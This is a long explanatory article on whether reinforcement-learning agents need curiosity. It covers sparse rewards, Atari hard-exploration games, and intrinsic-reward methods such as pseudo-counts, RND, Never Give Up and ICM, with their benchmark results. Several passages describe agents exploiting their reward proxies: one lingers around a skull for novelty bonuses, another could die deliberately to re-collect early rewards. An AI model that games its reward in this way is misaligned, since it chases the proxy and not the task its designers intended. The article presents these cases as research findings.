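# Do capable learning agents need curiosity? Intrinsic motivation, exploration and what might replace them

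## What is curiosity in a learning machine, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Artificial curiosity is a group of machine learning techniques that reward a program for encountering something new, surprising or informative, whether or not this helps with its task. Many papers call it intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. The techniques belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Researchers have worked on them since the early 1990s because a program that learns only from its score has little to learn from when the score rarely changes. Some researchers doubt that "curiosity" is a good name for these techniques, but whether a capable machine needs them is a separate and harder question.

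### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning treats behaviour as a loop. An agent, which is any system that acts and observes in steps, receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation and a number called the reward. The reward comes from the task, such as points in a video game or minus one for every second before a robot reaches the door. Most papers call this extrinsic reward, which means the same as "external reward".

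The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Learning means changing these probabilities so that the agent collects more reward over the long run, and the usual measure of the long run is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

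The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 70 steps later counts for about 0.49. Many methods estimate the value of each action in each situation, which is the return to expect from taking it, and correct the estimate as rewards come in.

A program that learns to label photographs is given its examples, but a reinforcement-learning agent sees only the results of its own actions. At every step it must choose between exploiting, which means taking the action that has earned the most reward so far, and exploring, which means trying an action whose results it hardly knows. An agent that exploits too early gets stuck with mediocre behavior, and one that never stops exploring wastes what it has learned. The most common compromise is a crude one called "ε-greedy" exploration, in which the agent usually takes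 the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. Amin and colleagues, following a 1992 division by Sebastian Thrun, classify this as undirected exploration, because the agent doesn't use what it has learned about its own ignorance to decide where to explore.

### When the reward never comes

Random variation works well enough when rewards are frequent, but it fails when they are rare. An example is a chain of 20 steps with two buttons at each step. One button moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of the chain and no reward before that.

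An agent that presses buttons at random completes the 20-step chain with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. An attempt lasts about two presses on average, so the expected wait is about 2.1 million presses, which is still feasible for a computer. Doubling the chain to 40 steps raises the expected number of attempts to about 1.1 trillion.

An agent that learns from reward alone learns nothing from its failures while it waits. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) explains why, using a close variant of this chain, which theorists call a combination lock and which the paper traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. Q-learning is a standard method that stores one value for each action in each situation. If all the values start at zero, an attempt that ends without reward also yields zero, so the values stay the same even after half a million failures.

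Now suppose the agent records which buttons it has tried. When a press sends it back to the start, it presses the other button at that step next time, so each failure settles one step for good. There can be at most 20 failures, and on average there are 10. In the worst case the agent succeeds on attempt 21, after 230 presses. With A buttons, the worst case is 20 × (A − 1) failures, while random play needs A²⁰ attempts on average. As the chain gets longer, the number of presses grows polynomially for the systematic method and exponentially for random play.

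The gap appears only in tasks with long sequences of choices. In a bandit problem, where the agent chooses among slot machines and each choice stands alone, ε-greedy exploration is only somewhat wasteful. Over T rounds, the reward it misses grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for a good method. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes this comparison, then shows that the same strategy needs on the order of 2^H rounds to achieve anything on a combination lock of length H.

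To reach an untried button at step 15, the note-taking agent must first press 14 buttons that it already understands, and those presses bring no reward and teach it nothing new. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this problem with a version of the chain. A diver starts at the top left of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal odds, and the N moves to the right that lead there carry a total penalty of 0.01. An agent that maximises expected reward in the current dive never goes, because the chest is worth zero on average and the penalty makes the trip a net loss. Random jitter needs about 2^N dives. An agent that values information, but only what the next step will reveal, also fails: once it has learned which button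 means "right" in the first square, pressing it again teaches nothing new, so it stops. To succeed, an agent must consider where an action leads and what it could learn from there, which Osband and colleagues call deep exploration. An agent that assumes treasure until it has seen otherwise finds the right policy within N dives.

Researchers still use such locks as tests. *EUBRL* (2025) includes the diving task among its benchmarks, and *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a harder lock with two branches, one ending in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1.0. An agent can settle for the smaller reward and never find the larger. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call rewards that mislead the agent in this way deceptive, and distinguish them from sparse rewards, which come only after long, exact sequences of actions. Their example is a robot searching for survivors after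 a disaster. Survivors are few, so the reward is sparse. If the designers also penalise damage to the robot, the reward becomes deceptive, because early exploration is much more likely to break something than to find anyone. Problems with either kind of reward count as hard-exploration problems.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!

Toy chains can look contrived, but the problem became widely known through two games for the Atari 2600, a home console whose games researchers use to test learning agents.

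In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides a small figure through a labyrinth of rooms, climbing ladders and ropes, jumping gaps, and avoiding or killing monsters. Collecting keys, jewels and other objects raises the score, and keys also open doors. The player starts with five lives, according to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), and reappears in the same room after losing one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes three levels of 24 rooms each, laid out as a pyramid. The first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the figure must go down a ladder, cross by a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Falling or touching the skull kills the figure. Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with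 Discovered Options* (2026). *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) breaks the route into plain instructions, and an agent that has correctly followed seven of them still has a score of zero.

The deep Q-network, which made reinforcement learning from screen images famous in 2015, learned to play many Atari games well. It combined Q-learning with a neural network that estimates values from pixels, and it explored by sometimes taking random actions (the ε-greedy method). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that it scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, which is more than a month of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) gives a score of 4,367 for a human expert and an average of 4.2 for Gorila, a version of the same program spread over many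 machines. A different algorithm, A3C, also scored 0 after 200 million frames in the natural-language study, and the trained agent tended to die almost immediately.

These agents probably touched the key occasionally. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) estimates that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. At the usual four frames per decision, a random player would get the key roughly a hundred times in 200 million frames. A deep Q-network would probably get it less often, because it plays at random only a small part of the time after its early training. A few dozen successes among tens of millions of steps seem to have been too few for the network to learn from.

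The rewards in Pitfall! are deceptive as well as sparse. The player runs through a jungle of 255 screens, above and below ground, looking for treasure among holes, deadly puddles and other hazards. Ecoffet and colleagues count only 32 positive rewards in the whole game, while many ordinary actions incur small penalties. An agent that learns from this score first discovers that it loses points by moving. It then settles on standing still, or shuffling back and forth near the start, for a score of about zero, which is the correct choice given the rewards it has seen.

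Pitfall! remains hard. Lintunen and Machado report that, to their knowledge, no agent that learns from a single running copy of the game has ever achieved a positive return in it, their own included. Yet a fifth of the way through training that agent had acquired skills for crossing a deadly puddle and for leaping holes and climbing out again after a fall. It could move about the jungle competently and still had not found a net profit there. (Programs that can save the game and return to earlier positions do much better, but they are solving an easier problem.)

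### Paying the agent for something else

If the task's reward is too rare to learn from, the designer can add another that is not. The standard form is

r = r_external + β × r_intrinsic

where r_intrinsic is a score that the agent computes from its own experience and β sets how much it counts. Everything else in the algorithm stays the same. The intrinsic part may pay for visiting places that the agent has rarely been (a count bonus), for observations that its predictions got wrong (prediction error), or for learning, information or control. Suppose it pays for each link of the 20-step chain that the agent has seldom reached. An attempt that gets as far as link 5 now earns something, so ordinary learning makes the presses that led there more likely, and later attempts tend to fail further along. The designer has turned one reward in the far distance into a trail of small ones.

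The drawback is that the agent maximises something other than what the designer wants. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 after 20 steps, while in one corner of the same world r_intrinsic stays at 0.5 at every step. With β = 0.2, the corner adds 0.1 per step, or 2 over the same 20 steps, so the agent gets more reward by staying there. For this reason, most designs make the intrinsic reward fade as a situation becomes familiar. Some instead drop the external term, so the agent learns from intrinsic reward alone. Amin and colleagues reserve "intrinsically motivated" for these methods and classify added bonuses separately, but much of the literature uses the term for both.

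The ideas came from psychology. In 1960 Daniel Berlyne distinguished specific exploration, which aims to learn a particular thing, from diversive exploration, which relieves boredom. Jürgen Schmidhuber published an early program with a curiosity reward in 1991. The terms "intrinsic reward" and "intrinsically motivated" reinforcement learning came later, and *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) credits Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and their coworkers with coining them.

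### Three things called curiosity

Seeing an agent open a chest does not show why it did so, though an observer may well call it curious. Arguments about whether machines need curiosity tend to go wrong by inferring the motive from the act alone.

In the loosest sense, curiosity is information-seeking behaviour, meaning any action that gathers information, whatever the reason. A survey robot that measures air pollution along a fixed course meets this definition, even though its designers chose the whole route and nothing in the robot favours gaining information.

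Instrumental information-seeking is narrower, because the agent gathers information only when it expects to earn more external reward with it. In the diver's chest example, suppose the agent already knows the way and has ten dives left. The first dive has an expected reward of −0.01, because treasure and bomb cancel out on average, leaving only the 0.01 penalty for the trip. But half the time the chest holds treasure, and each of the nine remaining dives then earns 0.99. The plan's expected reward is 0.5 × 9 × 0.99 − 0.01, or about 4.4, compared with zero if the agent never looks. The agent therefore has reason to look without any added bonus. Theorists call the gain from acting after learning something, instead of before, the value of information.

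A curiosity drive is a lasting disposition to treat novelty, surprise or learning as rewarding in itself. People clearly have something like this. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which participants spent tokens to see the answers to trivia questions, and a review of cases where people accepted pain or risk for information they had no practical use for. The closest machine equivalent is an agent trained only on intrinsic reward.

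We can distinguish instrumental seeking from a drive by telling the agent in the diving task that this dive is its last. An instrumental seeker then skips the unopened chest, because the trip loses 0.01 on average and there will be no later dive in which to use the knowledge. An agent whose weighted intrinsic reward for an unopened chest exceeds 0.01 still goes.

In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) distinguish exploration, where an agent needs information for a task, from curiosity, where it creates its own goals and learns "for the sake of learning". Yet they justify curiosity on practical grounds, since such learning should help the agent adapt to a wide range of later problems. This blurs the distinction a little, because the agent seeks information for its own sake but the designer wants it for its later use. Evidence that a curiosity drive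 is useful to designers therefore does not show that an agent must have one, since the designer might get the same adaptability some other way.

### Is an intrinsic reward curiosity at all?

In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) argue that "curiosity" is the wrong name for most of this work, because intrinsic rewards produce behaviour "conceptually unlike curiosity". They illustrate this with a picture of a mug with writing that runs out of view. A reader who wonders what it says turns the mug, reads the rest and loses interest. An intrinsic reward for reaching a situation instead encourages the learner to return to that situation or to ones very like it.

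They want specific curiosity instead, which is the desire for a particular piece of information. Their longer survey draws five properties of it from the psychological literature. It directs the learner toward an answer, stops once the learner has the answer, and also stops if something distracts the learner. People seek out situations that provoke it, as buyers of mystery novels do, and over time it builds on what they already know. The situation that raises the question must be different from the one that answers it, because a situation that supplied the answer would never have raised the question.

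To show that a program can have some of these properties, they built an agent for a grid of 11 by 11 squares with no external reward. Visiting the central square triggers curiosity about a randomly chosen target square near the top. A temporary set of values then leads the agent straight to the target, and the program erases those values on arrival. A second, permanent set records lasting preferences. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the central square gained the most permanent value, with a trail of rising values leading to it, while the target squares gained little. The agent came to prefer the place where its curiosity started over the places where it was satisfied, which is the bookshop pattern that the longer paper describes.

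The objection is hard to dispute as a point about words and psychology, but it is weaker as a criticism of the engineering. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that they programmed by hand both what provokes the agent's curiosity and where the answer lies, and recognising one's own ignorance is surely the difficult part. The agent also had no task, so the experiment cannot show that specific curiosity helps an agent to succeed at one. They grant that repeated visits are useful because they keep an agent near the edge of what it has explored, and because a single observation proves little in a partly random world. Their strongest complaint is that an agent can collect a reward for novelty only after it has seen the novel thing, by which time the thing is no longer new. An explorer needs a way to head for places it has not yet seen, which requires some form of planning that a bonus alone does not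 supply.

### What "agents need curiosity" could mean

The claim that capable agents need curiosity is really three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that agents need curiosity to learn, because a learner that starts out ignorant will not master a task with sparse rewards without some search for information. The chain example strongly supports this claim if "curiosity" means only information-seeking behaviour. But the agent need not do all the seeking itself. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* avoids the exploration problem by starting each round of play from a point already reached in a demonstration.

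A stronger claim is that agents need curiosity as a separate reward, a term such as β × r_intrinsic added to the task's own. The same toy problems count against this, because neither the note-taking agent on the chain nor the diver who assumed treasure until proved wrong had such a term. But those problems were tiny, and Osband and colleagues concede that designing optimistic algorithms that remain computable in problems of practical size is still a challenge. A defender of intrinsic rewards can therefore make a more practical claim, that a bonus is the least computationally demanding workable substitute for reasoning that no real agent has the computing power to do. Whether that is true depends on how well the alternatives work.

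The most ambitious claim is that agents need curiosity permanently, even after they have become competent. This seems wrong in a world that never changes, where continued exploration lowers performance. An agent that has solved the 20-step chain but still presses a random button one time in ten goes wrong at 5% of the steps, and so completes only about 36% of its attempts. But if somebody changes the combination, an agent that has stopped exploring will keep repeating the old one, and the agent that still explores has the advantage. Richard Sutton showed in 1990, using mazes whose layout changed, that an agent must take apparently inferior actions to learn well in such a world. His agent Dyna-Q+ received a bonus for each place that grew with the time since its last visit. Still, a changing world shows only that an agent must keep checking, which it could do purely for the sake of later external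 reward, without an intrinsic drive to explore.

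## How do novelty bonuses work, and how far did they get?

A novelty bonus pays an agent for reaching places where it has seldom been. The simplest version just counts. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited situation s, the bonus is

β / √N(s)

With β = 0.1, a place pays 0.1 on the first visit, 0.01 on the hundredth and 0.001 on the ten-thousandth.

### Why counting works in small worlds

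The square root comes from statistics. As an agent tries an action more times, the error in its estimate of the action's average reward shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of tries, so four times as many tries halve the error. The bonus is a rough measure of how wrong the estimate could still be, and adding it to the estimate gives the highest value the action could plausibly have. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty.

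Suppose button A has given an average reward of 0.5 over 100 presses and button B has given 0.4 over 4 presses. With β = 0.4, A's average plus bonus is 0.54 and B's is 0.6, so the agent presses B. If B keeps giving 0.4, its total falls to 0.533 by its ninth press and the agent returns to A. Acting on an overestimate produces the data that correct it, whereas an underestimate can last forever if the agent never tries the action again.

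In a task with many steps, the bonus also has to influence the choices that lead up to the unfamiliar place. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* describes how Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman arranged this in 2008, by putting the bonus inside the calculation of long-run value:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) + β / √N(s, a) ]

Here R(s, a) is the average reward the agent has seen for action a in situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. Since V(s′) already includes later bonuses, a rarely tried button at step 15 of the chain raises the value of the 14 familiar presses that lead to it. This produces the deep exploration needed for the diving task. In worlds small enough for a table of every situation and action, there is a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy after a finite time. But Zico Kolter and Andrew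 Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent stops exploring too soon.

### Counting screens that never repeat

A table of counts doesn't help when the agent sees images. In the Atari game Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a busy road, and the cars are in different places on each crossing. Almost every screen is new, so almost every exact count is zero. The bonus is then about equally large everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to explore one place over another.

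*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, by Marc Bellemare and colleagues, replaces the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens it has seen so far. Let p be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and p′ the probability after the model has trained on it once more. If the model worked by plain counting, and this screen made up N of the n screens so far, then

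p = N / n and p′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues treat N and n as unknowns. The equation for p gives n = N/p. Substituting this into the equation for p′ gives p′(N/p + 1) = N + 1, and rearranging gives the pseudo-count:

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

To check the formula, suppose a screen has appeared 2 times in 100, so p = 2/100 and p′ = 3/101. The top of the fraction is 2/100 × 98/101 and the bottom is 98/10,100, so N = 2.

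The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. A screen that resembles many earlier ones already has a fairly high probability, and seeing it hardly changes that probability, so its pseudo-count is large even if that exact screen has never appeared before. The probability of a strange screen might rise from p = 0.0001 to p′ = 0.001 after one sighting, which gives a pseudo-count of about 0.11 and a large bonus.

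In a test on Freeway, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side of the road was almost zero on the first crossing, and on average it then grew in proportion to the number of real crossings. But the pseudo-counts for the far side and the starting position were only a fraction of the true counts, 1,285 and about 140,000. Pseudo-counts are therefore better for judging which of two screens is more familiar than for estimating how often either has appeared.

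In Montezuma's Revenge, a variant of the deep Q-network with a pseudo-count bonus learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million. Without the bonus, the A3C algorithm failed to do at least 50% better than random play on 15 of 60 Atari games; with it, that number fell to 10. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) tested whether better modelling improved exploration by using a much stronger density model, the neural network PixelCNN. One difficulty is that the theory requires the model to learn more and more slowly, in the same way that each new sighting shifts a true frequency by less than the one before.

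### Random Network Distillation

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues measured novelty without a density model. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network learns to output the same numbers for the screens the agent visits. The bonus for a screen is the squared difference between the two outputs.

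The method works because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs similar to those they have trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new ones. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the bonus should fade with experience. This avoids the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent keeps earning bonuses from unpredictable events forever.

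The target network cannot adapt, so the program must rescale each pixel using its running average and spread. Otherwise, the target's outputs may carry very little information about the screen. The agent also estimates future external and intrinsic reward separately. The external estimate stops at "game over", while the intrinsic one continues into the next game. If the intrinsic estimate stopped too, the agent would lose all future novelty by dying, and it might avoid a risky jump into an unseen room. If the external estimate continued, the agent could collect an early reward, die deliberately and repeat the cycle.

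On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, or roughly a year of continuous play. The same standard learning algorithm, PPO, averaged 2,497 without the bonus, and the average human score was 4,753. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and finished the level. Even with no external reward, the agent regularly found more than half the rooms. Its score also rose, because it had to pick up keys to reach new places.

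But RND averaged −3 on Pitfall!, and on Montezuma's Revenge, once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach alive. They also report that the agent rarely saved enough keys to finish the first level, and did so only by accident. The level has four keys and six doors. Each key works once and the last two doors stand one behind the other, so the agent must save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. But opening those easier doors earns a reward, and the novelty of holding on to a key was too small to make up for losing it.

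*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* remains a starting point for newer designs. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different situations are independent. According to the paper, this assumption may fail for situations that look alike.

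### Never Give Up and Agent57

If a novelty bonus fades permanently, an agent can lose its incentive to pass through familiar places to reach new ones. After the agent has crossed the same corridor in a thousand games, a count bonus there has dropped to about 3% of its original size, even though an unexplored room may still lie beyond it.

Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, dealt with this by combining two kinds of novelty. For novelty within an episode (one play of the game), the agent has a memory that starts empty each time. It compares each new screen with the most similar ones in the memory and receives roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of close matches. The corridor therefore pays in full again at the first crossing of every game. For lifetime novelty, the program computes a factor α from the RND error, scaled so that an average error gives 1. The full intrinsic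 reward is

r_intrinsic = r_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The bonus for a screen that is new in the current episode and unusual over the agent's whole life can be up to five times the bonus for one that is only new in the episode. The lifetime factor never reduces the bonus below the within-episode amount, so the agent keeps exploring.

The comparison between screens leaves out whatever the agent cannot affect. A separate network learns to predict which action came between two successive screens, and the memory stores that network's description of each screen. Badia and colleagues tested this in mazes whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Their agent searched each branch to its end before backtracking, while an agent with plain RND moved back and forth because the changing colours made every screen look new.

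Because this intrinsic reward is permanent, an agent trained on it would never concentrate fully on the score. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in a single network, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3. The policies with higher β explore, and the policy with β = 0, which aims only at external reward, plays the evaluation games. Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, above the human figure of about 6,500. This was the first positive average on that game without demonstrations, hand-made features or manipulation of the game's state. (Never Give Up learned from 256 copies of the game at once, so this does not conflict with Lintunen and Machado's remark about agents that learn from a single copy.) The agent crossed 14 rooms before it reached its first reward.

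The 32 policies shared the available playing time equally, even on games where most of them were useless. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made the agent learn which policies to use. Each policy has its own β and its own discount factor, which sets how much weight later rewards get. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32, favouring those that have recently scored well or that it has seldom tried. The algorithm rates policies only by external score, so exploratory policies keep their share of playing time only while they help the agent score. On Gravitar and Beam Rider, the preferred policy was exploratory at first and less so later, while on Hero a high β remained best throughout.

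Agent57 also estimates external and intrinsic value with separate networks. A small test in an empty room with one coin, where taking the coin ended the episode, showed the benefit. The policy with β = 0 should walk straight to the coin, while the most exploratory policy should visit every other square and avoid it. A single network trained on both policies could not represent such different values well, and the coin-seeking policy got worse as the intrinsic reward grew. Separate networks made that policy far more robust to the increase.

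Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of play, for the last, Skiing. Skiing is difficult because the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, which makes it a problem of credit assignment rather than exploration. Later work reduced the amount of training needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that an agent called MEME scored about 41,000 on the game Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had about 3,100 after a billion.

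### How much of this did the bonuses achieve?

Besides having different bonuses, the agents in this history use different learning algorithms and far more experience than their predecessors, so their scores alone cannot show how much the novelty bonuses contributed.

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared exploration methods using the same learning agent. They took Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, and added one bonus at a time: pseudo-counts, RND, or the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which gives a bonus for prediction error. They tuned each method on Montezuma's Revenge, then ran it with the same settings on other games for 200 million frames. For comparison, they ran two methods without bonuses, ε-greedy exploration and NoisyNets, which adds adjustable noise to the network's weights.

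On Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus beat ε-greedy exploration, and the 2016 pseudo-count, at about 5,000 points, did as well as the newer methods. But on five of the six hard-exploration games, the bonuses did only about as well as ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy won clearly. Montezuma's Revenge is therefore the main support for the paper's claim that bonuses improve performance on hard-exploration games. On the easy games, pseudo-counts lowered the score everywhere except Seaquest, while RND and the curiosity module matched ε-greedy. The fuller version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), concludes that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may be due more to changes in the agents' architecture than to better exploration.

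The test was a little unfair to RND. Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus, without the separate value estimates and other techniques from the original paper, and trained it on a tenth as much experience. They also tried only four easy games. But results from *Never Give Up* support the same conclusion. The table compares RND and Never Give Up with R2D2, which has no bonus and is the agent Never Give Up is built on.

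| Game | Human | RND, 2 billion frames | R2D2 without bonus, 35 billion frames | Never Give Up, 35 billion frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,800 | 8,200 | 2,300 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | 6,500 | −3 | −3.5 | 8,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,600 | 8,700 | 32,500 | 100,000 |
| Gravitar | 3,400 | 3,900 | 13,300 | 14,100 |
| Venture | 1,200 | 1,900 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Solaris | 12,300 | 3,300 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

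On four of these six hard-exploration games, R2D2 without a bonus scored higher than PPO with RND, though R2D2 had far more experience. When the same agent was compared with and without Never Give Up's bonus, using the same amount of experience, the bonus made a large difference on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, and little or none on the other three. The bonus can hurt performance on easier games such as Breakout, where Never Give Up scored 533 and R2D2 without a bonus scored 838.

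In *Agent57*, Badia and colleagues also gave R2D2 a bandit that chose only among discount factors, with no intrinsic reward. This agent beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games. Novelty bonuses therefore seem nearly essential for this family of agents on a few games and unnecessary on most. Even on those few games, the comparison shows only that bonuses beat random variation of actions. It doesn't test them against alternatives such as Go-Explore, which returns to promising places and explores from there.

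### Small settings and kinds of novelty

Results with the same bonus also vary between laboratories. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented eight intrinsic rewards on top of PPO and changed one setting at a time. In Super Mario Bros., with no external reward, RND scored zero when the program divided pixel values by 255 instead of rescaling them by their running average and spread. On a small key-and-door puzzle, the *RLeXplore* version of RND solved 82% of episodes after a million steps, while an earlier published version had solved none. Differences this large between versions of one method could easily hide any real difference between methods.

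No single configuration worked best everywhere. RIDE, which rewards actions that change the scene, did best in Mario when its auxiliary networks trained on 1% of the agent's experience, but in a larger key-and-door puzzle it did best when they trained on all of it. Yuan and colleagues report that nearly every method needs its bonus rescaled in some way, yet their list of best settings leaves RND's bonus unscaled in both environments. Estimating value separately for external and intrinsic reward helped in a maze game, although Burda and colleagues had seen no benefit when both rewards stopped at the end of the episode. When the maze changed every time, the bonuses gave no significant advantage over external reward alone, partly because some mazes put the goal near the start.

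The agent's observations matter as much as these settings. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compared four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. Two were a count bonus and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The third, maximum entropy, rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random. The fourth, DIAYN, rewards it for developing skills that a classifier can tell apart.

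When given a compact code for each nearby square, agents learned fastest with counting in all four worlds. Counting also performed best in the largest key-and-door world, where PPO alone struggled. With colour images of the same squares, counting did poorly in most of the worlds, even though the program grouped similar images before counting them. Maximum entropy, which doesn't require deciding which screens are alike, did slightly better. DIAYN generally earned the least external reward with either input, since an agent can make its skills easy to tell apart by going to a few distinctive corners and never reaching the key.

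The image condition used the same worlds or, in one case, a smaller one, so the difficulty was in recognising when two images showed the same situation. Tuning may also have contributed, because Kayal and colleagues reused the settings from the compact observations for the images, and Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that settings often do not transfer even between two simple games.

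## What happens when an agent is rewarded for surprise?

Another family of intrinsic rewards measures surprise instead of counting visits. The agent trains a world model, a network that takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts the next observation. The reward is the size of its mistake:

r_intrinsic = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

Rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors should lead it to unfamiliar places, if the model predicts worst where the agent has the least experience. The experience it gathers there should then train the model until the errors, and so the reward, shrink. If the model gives probabilities, the usual measure of surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the event that occurred. An event with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise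 of 10 bits.

### One step of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Predicting an image pixel by pixel is a poor basis for a reward for surprise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

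Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts a learned description of the image instead. Suppose the agent is in a maze from the game Doom and steps forward. An encoder network turns the view before the step into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s), and the view after it into another, φ(s′). A second network, the inverse model, looks at both lists and guesses which of the four possible actions the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder as well as itself. A third network, the forward model, receives φ(s) and the true action and predicts φ(s′). The reward is its error, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

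r_intrinsic = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The guessing task determines what the 288 numbers describe. To tell a left turn from a right turn, the encoder has to register how the walls moved, but recording a flicker in the corner of the screen doesn't help. The task also keeps the encoder from giving every view the same numbers. An encoder trained only to make prediction easy could do that, which would leave no errors and no reward. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses the guessing task to prevent the same problem in a world model meant for use in its own right.

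In the maze, the agent got a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From a start 270 steps away, the A3C algorithm alone never found it, while A3C with the module succeeded every time. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in two of three runs, and a version that predicted pixels failed in all three. Pathak and colleagues then replaced 40% of the image with white noise and repeated the 270-step task. The module still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel version did much worse than before. When they used random numbers as the intrinsic reward, no agent reached the vest, so the module's benefit did not come just from adding randomness to the reward.

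By their own account, good features should cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else. The guessing task directly encourages the encoder to capture only what the agent controls. Seeing an approaching car is little help in guessing which action the agent just took, so the encoder may leave the car out.

### Fifty-four worlds without a score

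In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended. In some games, that signal reveals much of the task. For example, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will play Breakout well.

They compared four descriptions of the screen for the forward model to predict. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Features from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, did reasonably well but were unstable. The two best were the inverse-dynamics features of Pathak and colleagues and, surprisingly, the output of a network with fixed random weights. Agents using inverse-dynamics features earned more game points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and those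 using random features did so in 70%. Random features have the advantage of giving the forward model a fixed target, but learned features seemed to transfer better. Training on the first level of Super Mario Bros. helped only the agent with inverse-dynamics features on a later level with a night-time colour scheme.

More computing power helped too. The 2017 Mario agent, also trained without a score, got a little over 30% of the way through the first level and stopped at a pit that can only be crossed with an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. With a better learning algorithm and 2,048 copies of the game running at once, the 2018 agent discovered 11 levels.

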